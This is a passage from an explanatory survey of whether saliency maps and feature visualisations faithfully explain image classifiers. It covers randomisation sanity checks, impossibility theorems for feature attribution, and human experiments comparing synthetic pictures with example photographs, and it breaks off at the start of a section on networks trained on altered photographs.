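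The map also does not show that the flag matters as a symbol. The French tricolour has the same colours as the American flag, and every image tagged "america" counted as freedom in the training data. A classifier that had linked those colours to freedom would respond to the tricolour even if it had learned nothing about the French Revolution.

The other example is *Triumph of the Virtues over the Vices*, painted by Paolo Fiammingo around 1592. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues computed maps for three classes on this painting. The map for comfort is brightest near a figure relaxing on a couch, and the map for freedom is brightest around angels, clouds and a raised sword. They suspect that the images tagged with freedom contain many raised swords and flying figures, which one could check by counting them.

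This comparison is more informative than the agreement between the three versions of *Liberty*. The painting and the frozen layers are the same for every class, so the difference between the maps must come from the last layer. But two sets of random weights there would usually produce different maps too. A couch highlighted under "comfort" is persuasive because it fits the word, and the team evaluated the maps by eye, knowing which class each one was for. A map also does not show how high the score is, because software usually stretches each map over the full range of colours. A class with a very low score can therefore look as vivid as the winning one.

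### Saints with known attributes

Christian saints have agreed lists of identifying features in paintings, which a concept like freedom lacks, so researchers can compare a heat map for a saint with what an expert would look for. *A Data Set and a Convolutional Model for Iconography Classification in Paintings* (2020) introduced a collection called ArtDL and a classifier for ten saints. The classifier's class activation maps highlighted Mary Magdalene's ointment jar, Jerome's lion or red hat, and the arrows in Sebastian's body.

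These were selected examples, but Pinciroli Vago, Milani and colleagues (2021) scored the maps systematically in *Comparing CAM Algorithms for the Identification of Salient Image Features*. They used the same classifier, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and refined on ArtDL's 42,479 images. They drew 2,957 boxes around saints' attributes in 823 paintings, kept the part of each map brighter than a threshold, and measured its overlap with the boxes as intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size that share two thirds of their area have an IoU of 0.5.

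The best method depended on the measure. Smooth Grad-CAM++, which averages Grad-CAM++ over noisy copies of the image, matched single attributes best because it produces small, separate patches. Grad-CAM was best at covering all of a saint's attributes together. CAM marked the smallest irrelevant area, mainly because it marked little overall, and it missed more attributes than the others.

The average IoU of 55% is the figure most likely to mislead. It compares a single box around the whole Grad-CAM map with a box around the whole saint, so it does not show how well the maps locate jars, lions or arrows. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) cites it as a measure of overlap with iconographic elements. The figure may also be too high, because the procedure for drawing the boxes began by keeping only images on which all four methods reached a minimum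 overlap (24% for whole saints and 16.5% for single attributes).

Some of the apparent mistakes were informative. On Dürer's *Saint Jerome*, the maps marked an hourglass, which sometimes appears as an attribute of the saint but was missing from the list. On Perugino's *Baptism of Christ*, they marked both John the Baptist and Christ. ArtDL has no class for Christ, and most of its pictures of John show him baptising, so the classifier probably learned to use Christ as a sign of John. Several maps also covered parts of the picture frame.

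These scores depend both on whether the classifier uses the attributes and on whether the map shows what the classifier uses. If a classifier recognised Jerome by the frame, a faithful map would mark the frame and score badly. A map that always marked the middle of the painting would often score well because it would cover the saint, regardless of what the classifier used. Separating the two factors would require also scoring such a map, or maps from an untrained network, but the comparison covers only four versions of class activation mapping applied to one trained classifier.

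Later work on art has not settled this. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* says that few studies apply such methods to art. It describes one by Diem and Mandl, in which networks attributed portrait prints to artists. A convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps concentrated on textures left by the printing technique, while a vision transformer's attention maps concentrated on the person portrayed. The networks may well differ in this way, but each was paired with a different mapping method, so the methods could also explain part of the difference.

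### Replacing the network with a random one

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that needs no list of correct attributes. If a heat map explains a network, replacing the network with one that has learned nothing relevant should change the map. They made this replacement, called a null network here, in two ways.

For the weight test, they computed a heat map for an image using a trained network. Then they replaced the weights of the last layer with random values and computed the map again, adding one more randomised layer each time until they reached the first. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left all the others as trained. The main network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 stages. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and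 Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothes.

For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of them. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared this network's heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran this test only on the images of digits and clothes.

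They compared maps by eye and with several measures. Rank correlation compares how two maps order the pixels by importance, either keeping or ignoring the sign of each pixel's value. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more scattered |
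| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Outline remains, signs change | Outline remains, signs change |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also hardly changed when the weights became random. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that gradient maps and Grad-CAM pass the test, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail.

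Gradient × input and integrated gradients retain the outline because they multiply by the image. In an image of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the weights are. Only the digit's pixels can receive a nonzero value, and the digit remains visible even if those values are random. A viewer who ignores the signs sees much the same map as before, but the rank correlation computed with signs drops to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized.

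Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation. Coarse, smooth maps may score as similar on this measure even when their bright spots move. The tests also did not include Grad-CAM++, the method used to make the maps of Delacroix's painting.

### Why an edge detector looks like an explanation

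Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a network nor training data. The output closely resembled some of the heat maps. On a photograph of a bird, the edge detector outlines the bird, and a viewer who knows that the network answered "bird" may mistake the outline for the reason the network gave that answer.

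Convolution can produce such outlines without training. Take a network with one filter, whose weights 2, −3 and 2 are arbitrary. It slides the filter along a row of pixels, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The row has a single edge:

20, 20, 20, 20, 220, 220, 220, 220

On the dark stretch the filter gives 40 − 60 + 40 = 20, and on the bright stretch it gives 220. Both are positive, so the neurons there are active. Centred on the fourth pixel it gives 40 − 60 + 440 = 420, also active. Centred on the fifth it gives 40 − 660 + 440 = −180, so that one neuron is inactive. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the weights through which it reaches active neurons. If the two stretches continue beyond the ends of the row, the gradient map is

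1, 1, 1, −1, 4, −1, 1, 1

The map is flat across both uniform areas and stands out only around the edge, even though the network is untrained. This is because every pixel in a uniform area has the same pattern of active neurons around it, and the pattern changes only where the image does. Adebayo and colleagues prove this for a network with one convolutional layer and suggest that something similar may hold for deeper ones.

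Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation preserves more of the image than a gradient map does. Suppose a patch of the image has the two values (1, 0), and four filters respond to it. Two have the weights (1, 2) and two have (1, −2). In each pair, one filter raises the class score by some amount and the other lowers it by the same amount. The gradient adds the filters that raise the score and subtracts those that lower it, so everything cancels and leaves (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the two filters that lower the score and adds up the rest:

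(1, 2) + (1, −2) = (2, 0)

Guided backpropagation adds up many of the filters that respond to a patch, which produces a copy of the patch at twice its strength. These filters all resemble the patch to some degree, so in the sum the resemblance accumulates and their differences cancel.

Nie and colleagues prove that for a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, a guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class the map is meant to explain. The gradient map of the same network is approximately random noise. With filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of 1,000 filters are enough for a close copy of the image. They extend the argument to deeper random networks, where the values passed back to the first layer still behave like random numbers.

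The proof assumes random weights, so it does not apply directly to a trained network, but Nie and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a trained VGG-16. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the gradient map changed greatly when they chose another class at random, while the guided map stayed almost the same. They describe guided backpropagation as partial image recovery. This would also explain why its maps look so much better than gradient maps, since most of the detail would come from the photograph.

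### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that maps for a trained and an untrained network can look the same because of the image rather than the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit and an untrained one may too. Correct maps for the two networks would then look alike. Many ImageNet photographs also have one object in the middle.

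They therefore built tasks in which the correct map differs from what an untrained network would give. In one, each image contains a digit, either alone or with a rectangle or circle. One network learns to name the digit, and another learns to tell whether a rectangle, a circle or neither was added. In another task, two small photographs sit side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. Guided backpropagation marked the relevant object in both tasks. In the photograph task, maps from an untrained network covered both photographs.

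Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the network, at least in these tasks. This fits Nie and colleagues' account if the network's weights affect which region the method redraws, while the detail inside the region comes from the image. Such a map could correctly locate an espresso cup without showing whether the network responds to the handle, the foam or the colour. Yona and Greenfeld think the test, done properly, is so easy to pass that it hardly distinguishes between methods, so they do not conclude that guided backpropagation is a good one.

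Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that noise does very well on the test. The part of SSIM that compares patterns is

(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. With both variances at 1 and C at 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives about 0.5 and a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. A method that ignored the network and printed new random noise each time would have a covariance of about 0, and so would show almost the largest change the test can register. Gradient maps are noisy anyway, so their good results may partly reflect this.

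Their other objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it. A faithful map must leave the lake dark before and after the randomisation, so the two maps should be somewhat similar. Binder and colleagues also randomised single layers in ResNet-34, where shortcuts carry activations past each layer, and found that the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

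This objection applies to the freedom maps because all the layers that produce the activations A_k were trained on ImageNet. Suppose two channels have the activations (5, 1, 0) and (3, 4, 0) in the cells that contain the flag, a hand and smoke. With the weights 1 and 0.5 for freedom, the map is (6.5, 3, 0). With the random weights 0.2 and 0.9, it is (3.7, 3.8, 0). The smoke would be dark with any weights, so the only evidence of what the classifier learned from art and advertisements is the change in balance between the flag and the hand. Recomputing the Delacroix map a few hundred times with random weights in the last layer would show how often the flag lights up without the learned weights.

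Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which replaces the regions that a map ranks highest with a blurred copy and measures how fast the network's output falls. Guided backpropagation clearly beat gradient maps, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking by randomisation. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the neurons below in proportion to their contributions, also clearly beat those three methods. Two reasonable tests therefore support different conclusions about which maps to trust, although the occlusion test may have its own bias, since blurring does the most damage where an image has fine detail, which is also where guided backpropagation maps tend to be bright.

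Researchers who introduce new methods still use weight randomisation to test them. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its maps for a ResNet-18 resemble the originals less as more layers are randomised. It concludes that the method is sensitive to the network's weights, which the test can support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds similarly low correlations for its own method, but takes them to suggest that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees". This does not follow, because random noise would also have produced low correlations.

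### Limits on what attribution can predict

Even a map that depends on the network may not answer the question people bring to it, which is usually what would happen if part of the image were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that one group of methods can fail at this completely. The group includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs by a rule from game theory. These methods have two properties:

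- *Completeness*: the values assigned to all inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for this example and its average output for the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the value it would have had if its function were the whole model.

Completeness ties the attribution to the baseline, which may be far from the image being explained. Let t be the amount of flag in an image, from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 0.5. In model A, the freedom score always equals t. In model B, it rises from 0 to 0.7 as t goes from 0 to 0.3, then falls by 1 for each unit of t, so it is also 0.5 at t = 0.5. Because t is the only input, completeness fixes its attribution at 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in both models, even though a little more flag would raise the score in model A and lower it in model B.

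The theorem generalises this. For any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. Someone who uses only the attribution to decide which of two ways a model behaves is therefore not guaranteed to do better than a coin flip. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for the theorem to apply.

Training might still produce only well-behaved networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested whether attributions predict if the output is sensitive to a given input, and in which direction a small change in that input moves the output. On tabular data, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, while simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did better. On images, all five methods they tested performed close to random guessing.

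These results do not apply directly to the Delacroix map. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ because they are not complete in this sense, and the experiments did not include them. The image experiments also treated single pixels as the inputs, whereas a person looking at the painting wants to know about a flag.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another impossibility result, for much simpler functions. It shows that assigning one importance value to each input can fail when just one group of inputs is correlated, as the pixels of a flag are. It proposes assigning importance to groups of inputs instead. This suits images better, but a person or an algorithm must then decide which pixels belong together.

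Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on suitably altered inputs. For *Liberty Leading the People*, that would mean running the model on copies with the flag in other colours, the flag replaced by a bare pole, or the raised hands removed. A heat map can help to choose these edits, but they should also cover regions that it leaves dark.

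## Whether the pictures predict how the network treats real photographs

Feature visualisations differ from the photographs, paintings and advertisements that people use classifiers on. A visualisation therefore explains a classifier's ordinary behaviour only if a viewer can learn something from it about how the network responds to ordinary images. This may not be possible even if all the picture's content comes from the network. The speckled image that plain activation maximisation produces for "bell pepper" gets its high score from the network's weights, but nobody could use it to guess which photographs the network will label as bell peppers.

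### Activations layer by layer

If a network recognises cats in photographs partly through neurons that respond to paws and ears, a good feature visualisation for "cat" should activate the same neurons. To test this, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, fed photographs and feature visualisations to GoogLeNet (Inception V1) and recorded the activations in its 138 layers and sub-layers. For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images. The correlation is 1 if the neurons have the same order of activation strength for both images, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With five neurons, if the only difference is that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9.

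Any two photographs have something in common, so the raw correlation means little without a comparison. Geirhos and colleagues used two baselines: the correlation between photographs of the same class, s_same, and the correlation between photographs of different classes, s_diff. If s_vis is the correlation between a class's feature visualisations and its photographs, the normalised similarity is

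(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A value of 1 means that the visualisations resemble photographs of the class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means that they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of some other class do. If a cat photograph correlates in some layer at 0.5 with another cat photograph, at 0.3 with an aeroplane photograph and at 0.35 with the visualisation for "cat", the value is (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

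The pictures came from the Fourier method of 2017 and represented units in the last layer, where each unit corresponds to a known class. Comparing all the photographs of all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. Geirhos and colleagues therefore picked ten classes at random, made ten pictures for each, and compared only a fraction of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

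The normalised similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, a picture made for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

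Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly by recomputing the baselines with two other collections of photographs: ImageNet-V2, a newer set with the same classes, and NINCO, which shows only things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing still produced much more similar activations than a feature visualisation and an ImageNet photograph of its class did. Unfamiliar objects are therefore not enough to explain the result. But NINCO's images are still photographs, and feature visualisations may be even less like the images the network trained on.

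The measure compares activations position by position, so a visualisation that repeats eyes and fur all over the frame could score low because it activates the right filters in the wrong places. Summing each filter's activations over all positions before comparing them would show how much of the difference this causes. Dividing by the gap between the two baselines also magnifies small differences. Geirhos and colleagues dropped layers where that gap was less than 0.01, but in a layer where it is 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the raw correlation still moves the result by half the scale.

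This would be a serious problem for abstract concepts. The images that Martinez Pandiani and colleagues collected under "death" show very different things, so in the frozen layers of VGG-16, two of them may be no more alike than images from two different classes. The two baselines would then be nearly the same, and the measure would be useless in most layers.

Defenders of feature visualisation would also expect some low similarity, because a picture built from noise is supposed to leave out the sky and grass that photographs include. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in simple features such as edges and colours. But they argue that a useful picture should still match photographs in the layers that respond to parts of objects, and the pictures failed to match in many of the middle layers too.

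High similarity would not prove that a picture is faithful. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would score high, even though the unit ignores cows. A statue drawn by Stable Diffusion would probably score high too, since the network would process it much like any other image of a statue. The measure can detect pictures that a network processes in an unusual way, but not realistic content that a generator added.

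Geirhos and colleagues tested one network and one way of making pictures. Newer methods such as MACO and VITAL might do better, though a good result for VITAL would be partly circular, because VITAL makes its pictures by matching their activations to those of photographs.

### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

*Don't trust your eyes* also contains a theorem about how well a viewer can predict activations from an ideal form of the method. Suppose activation maximisation always finds the image with the highest activation, and the same procedure in reverse finds the image with the lowest. The viewer sees both images, knows both activations, and must predict the activation for any other image.

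Suppose two networks each give an image a freedom score that depends only on x, the amount of flag in the image, from 0 to 1. Both scores keep rising from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. Network A's score rises slowly to 0.1 at x = 0.5 and then quickly, while network B's rises quickly to 0.9 at x = 0.5 and then slowly. Activation maximisation produces the same picture for both, an image full of flag. But a photograph with half as much flag scores 0.1 on network A and 0.9 on network B. A viewer who has only the picture can do no better than guess 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 for either network.

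The proof uses slightly more extreme functions, one with its lowest value at the halfway point and the other with its highest. Given any function and any rule for predicting its values from its two images, there is another function with the same two images for which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least half the range. A viewer who always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than that. For many kinds of function, the two images therefore guarantee nothing beyond the range itself, not even that a viewer can tell whether the function's value for a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

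The guarantee depends on what else the viewer knows about the function:

| What the viewer knows | What the two images guarantee about other inputs |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network, trained or not | Nothing better than guessing the midpoint |
| It consists of straight pieces, or it never falls as the inputs rise | Nothing better than guessing the midpoint |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | Errors of a quarter of the range remain possible |
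| A limit on how fast it can change | A useful prediction only if the limit is low |
| It is linear in several inputs | Not enough in general |
| It is linear in one input, or constant | An exact prediction everywhere |

How much a maximising image constrains the score elsewhere depends on how fast the score can change. In the flag example, suppose the score can change by at most 1.2 for each unit of flag. It starts at 0, so at x = 0.5 it can be at most 0.6. It must reach 1 at x = 1, so at x = 0.5 it must also be at least 0.4, and the picture gives a fairly accurate prediction. With a limit of 2 or more, any value between 0 and 1 is possible there. Ordinary image classifiers are sensitive to changes too faint to see, so their limits are likely to be high. Robust networks tend to have lower limits, so there is reason to expect their pictures to be more informative.

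The method can fail even for a linear function if it has several inputs. For example, if two pixels have values between 0 and 1, the scores 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9 are both highest at (1, 0), where they equal 1, and lowest at (0, 1), where they equal 0. But for the image (1, 1), the first score is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. The maximising image is at the edge of the permitted range, so it shows whether each pixel raises or lowers the score, but not by how much.

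A constraint can solve this problem. In the earlier example with the score 3x₁ − x₂ and a penalty on size, the best image was (3, −1), whose values are the network's weights. A viewer who knew that the score was linear could use them to calculate the score of every other image. Geirhos and colleagues likewise mention that a penalty could make linear functions predictable. The constraint here makes the picture more informative than the unconstrained maximum, although hand-written constraints can also distort a picture.

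The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that trained networks differ from each other as much as networks A and B do. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often training produces them. Someone can also deliberately build a network whose pictures show content unrelated to how it treats ordinary images. Experiments are needed to find out whether the pictures help with an ordinary network that nobody has tampered with.

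### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict which of two new photographs strongly activates a channel in GoogLeNet. One photograph had a very high activation and the other a very low one, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In each trial, participants also saw nine images that strongly activate the channel and nine that activate it least. These eighteen reference images were either feature visualisations made with the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet.

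In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right in 82 ± 4% of trials with the synthetic pictures and 92 ± 2% with the photographs (± two standard errors). Without any reference images, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic pictures, and reached correct answers an average of 3.7 seconds faster.

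A second experiment tested 23 participants, ten of them experts, on 80 channels. With the same arrangement of images, accuracy was 72 ± 4% for synthetic pictures and 91 ± 3% for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was 64 ± 5% for synthetic pictures and 73 ± 4% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. In the first experiment, channels that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than channels picked at random, so the choice of channels does not fully explain the lower accuracy with synthetic pictures.

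These results support feature visualisation to a degree, since 82% and 72% are both well above chance. Surprisingly, however, photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline, worked better.

The reference photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because participants also had to judge photographs. The strongly activating references and the correct answer all came from the 200 or so images, out of 50,000, that activate the channel most, so they often had a lot in common. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly supposed to help with natural images. They add that defenders of synthetic pictures see an advantage in not having to resemble photographs, supposedly because this lets the pictures show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, the added precision should have helped participants. The reply is fair about prediction, but the task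 does not show whether participants knew what in a photograph caused the activation. Someone who chooses every photograph of a dog in snow will do well whether the channel responds to dogs or to snow.

### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different part. The square measured 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the 224 by 224 image. In one copy it was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants chose the copy that activated the channel more. If the photograph shows a dog in snow, for example, they need to know whether the dog's head or the snow affects the activation more, because both copies show the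 same dog and knowing that the channel responds to dogs is not enough to choose between them.

The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers and the two first authors. The main comparison used 50 crowdworkers in each of five groups, and each group saw different reference images:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic pictures | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs, alone, mixed with synthetic pictures, or blurred except for the patch that matters | 66 to 67%, depending on the version |
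| None | 60 ± 3% |

Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. Synthetic pictures had an advantage of 8 points over no pictures and 1 point over an alternative that scored 67 ± 3%, each with an uncertainty of about 5 points. The study found no evidence that synthetic pictures are better than photographs, but it was too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

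Even the 8 points may overstate how much people learned about particular channels. A simple rule that doesn't use the reference images was right 63% of the time: choose the copy in which the square covers the less varied region. Choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible did equally well. The crowdworkers without reference images scored lower than both rules, so a group that knew the rules in advance might have closed more than a third of the gap.

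The task may also have been too hard for any reference image to help much. Participants shown blurred photographs that pointed to the part that mattered still did no better than the others. The two first authors, who had designed the task, beat the crowdworkers by only 1 to 6 points. The squares were large and often covered several things at once, and participants did better when the two copies differed more in their activations. Smaller or better-shaped patches might reveal differences between explanations that did not show up in this experiment.

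In the earlier experiment, where participants had to recognise similar photographs, photographs led by 9 to 19 points. That lead disappeared when participants had to say which part mattered, as one would expect if much of the lead came from content that merely accompanies the cause. But if synthetic pictures isolated the cause, they should have done better than photographs, and they did not.

The 174-person study of MACO described earlier used the same type of task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also presents this study, lists VGG-16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and reports that accuracy depended on the network as well as the method. The study compared synthetic pictures with each other and with no pictures, so it can show that MACO improved on the 2017 method but not that it beats example photographs. In one part of their study, Görgün and colleagues had people rate how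 well a picture reflects the photographs that most activate a neuron. A picture that merely copied those photographs would have received top marks, so this rating also cannot show that a synthetic picture adds anything to them.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and most of the settings for feature visualisation come from work on it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks. The largest had 89 million weights, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

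People shown example photographs made correct predictions about 80% of the time for all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet. Photographs helped more than synthetic pictures for every network that the team tested with both. The team made no synthetic pictures for vision transformers because it saw no generally accepted method. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, and synthetic pictures tended to help less for the more accurate ones. This may be partly due to the method used to make the pictures, since its settings suit GoogLeNet best, although the team adjusted the most important settings for each network.

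Synthetic pictures helped significantly more for a robust version of ResNet-50 than for the ordinary version, and more than for every other network except GoogLeNet. This agrees with the theorem, in which a maximum is more informative when the rate of change has a low limit. Even for the robust network, photographs helped far more than synthetic pictures.

The most damaging result is that accuracy fell when the correct answer was a photograph that activated the unit slightly less strongly. In the standard task, the correct answer was one of the most activating images in the whole dataset. For ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP, the team replaced these query images with images from the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy with example photographs dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthetic pictures fell almost to chance.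 At the 95th and 85th percentiles, the team tested only example photographs, and accuracy fell further.

Feature visualisations may therefore help people recognise the few photographs that activate a unit most, but reveal little about the other 99%. Networks A and B likewise agree at the maximum but diverge below it. The unit might respond to one thing at the top of its range and to something else lower down, in which case the test would cover content that the pictures were not meant to show. The team looked for signs of this in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth tail without separate peaks. This makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since activations from two kinds of content could overlap. Even if the unit did respond to two kinds of content, the picture would mislead anyone who took it to describe the whole unit.

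Units within one network also vary a great deal. Using the same team's data, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether units that behave more linearly are easier to predict. They started activation maximisation from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient turned between steps. For 84 units in GoogLeNet, people's predictions tended to be more accurate when the gradient turned less at the very start (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy). But accuracy showed no relationship with how far the whole path strayed from a straight line. The theorem gives a reason to look for a link between linearity and predictability, though the evidence for one is weak so far.

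Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) also questioned the 50% baseline in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They repeated the task with two photographs but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little or nothing about the unit, so participants should have been guessing. They were still right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 (62 people, 95% confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0%) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 people, 51.3 to 55.9%). Participants could still use the weakly activating images. If these all show corn, for example, the photograph without corn is probably the right answer.

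The new baselines reverse the ranking of the two networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer scored about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23. The baselines matter less for the comparison between photographs and synthetic pictures, because photographs also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed participants a single strongly activating image and nothing to eliminate.

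Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants saw a MACO picture for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heat maps showing which parts of the photographs activate it. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders applied to six vision transformers, and the analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

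On the clicking task, where chance is 50, median scores ranged from 71 for the network DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images in the usual way. So people can apply what they learn from explanations to new photographs. But everyone saw the synthetic picture, the photographs and the heat maps together, so the study cannot show what the synthetic picture contributed. The location counted as correct also came from a heat map, made by covering random parts of the photograph and measuring the effect, but a different mapping method gave broadly the same order of networks.

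Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score and people's descriptions of its features agreed least. An explanation can make people feel they understand a network without improving their predictions.

### Example photographs as a rival explanation

Photographs from a dataset need no priors, generator or prompt. They did clearly better than synthetic pictures when people chose between two photographs, and about as well when people judged which covered part mattered. They also pass the layer-by-layer test automatically, since the network processes them like any other photograph. But a dataset supplies content just as a generator does, so these advantages don't mean that researchers should simply look at the images that activate a unit most.

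Suppose a unit responds only to torches, and 80% of the torch images in a collection show the Statue of Liberty. About seven of the nine images that activate the unit most will show the statue, and a viewer will probably conclude, wrongly, that the unit responds to it, even though all the images are real. The error arises because torches and the statue tend to appear together in the collection, just as the flag and the statue were correlated in the generator.

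A viewer who thinks a unit responds to a statue, when it actually responds to the statue's torch, could still usually pick which of two photographs activates it more. Suppose the strongly activating photograph always contains a torch and contains the statue 80% of the time, while the weakly activating one contains neither. The viewer chooses correctly whenever the statue is present and guesses otherwise, which gives a score of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. Covering the torch and the rest of the statue separately would expose the mistake. The high scores for example photographs in Borowski and colleagues' experiments are therefore good evidence that people can predict which photographs activate a unit, but weaker evidence that they know why.

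The theorem also applies to example photographs. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently nearby. Adding more top-ranked images reveals little about the middle of the ranking. Photographs from different levels of activation would help more, since a viewer could see where along the range the content changes.

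Synthetic pictures can still suggest a hypothesis that no photograph in the dataset would. For example, the waffles that Augustin and colleagues got from a waffle iron pointed to a mistake that CLIP also makes on real photographs. These experiments do not measure this advantage, because they ask people to choose between two given photographs. A fair test would count how many ideas people get from synthetic pictures and from photographs, and how many of these ideas turn out to be true when someone edits real images to check them.

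Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and always with other methods such as example images. In the occlusion experiment, however, combining five photographs with four synthetic pictures did not improve people's predictions. The combination may still be useful because the two kinds of image tend to mislead in different ways. If the photographs show torches held by statues and the synthetic picture shows only a torch, researchers can use the difference to decide what to cover up next.

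None of these experiments used abstract concepts, and testing one such as freedom would require an additional comparison. The channels in GoogLeNet have no names, so participants knew only what the reference images showed about them. But anyone asked which of two paintings has the higher freedom score can make a reasonable guess from the word alone. One group should therefore see the word with the picture of the statue, and another group only the word. If the groups do equally well, the picture did not help viewers predict the classifier's scores any better than the word alone.

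## Tests with known answers, and controls that separate network from generator

A researcher can alter a network's training images to control what it learns, then check whether an explanation method shows it. Such tests avoid the problem with the statue, where nobody can judge whether the picture is right because nobody knows what the classifier learned about freedom.

### Networks trained on altered photographs

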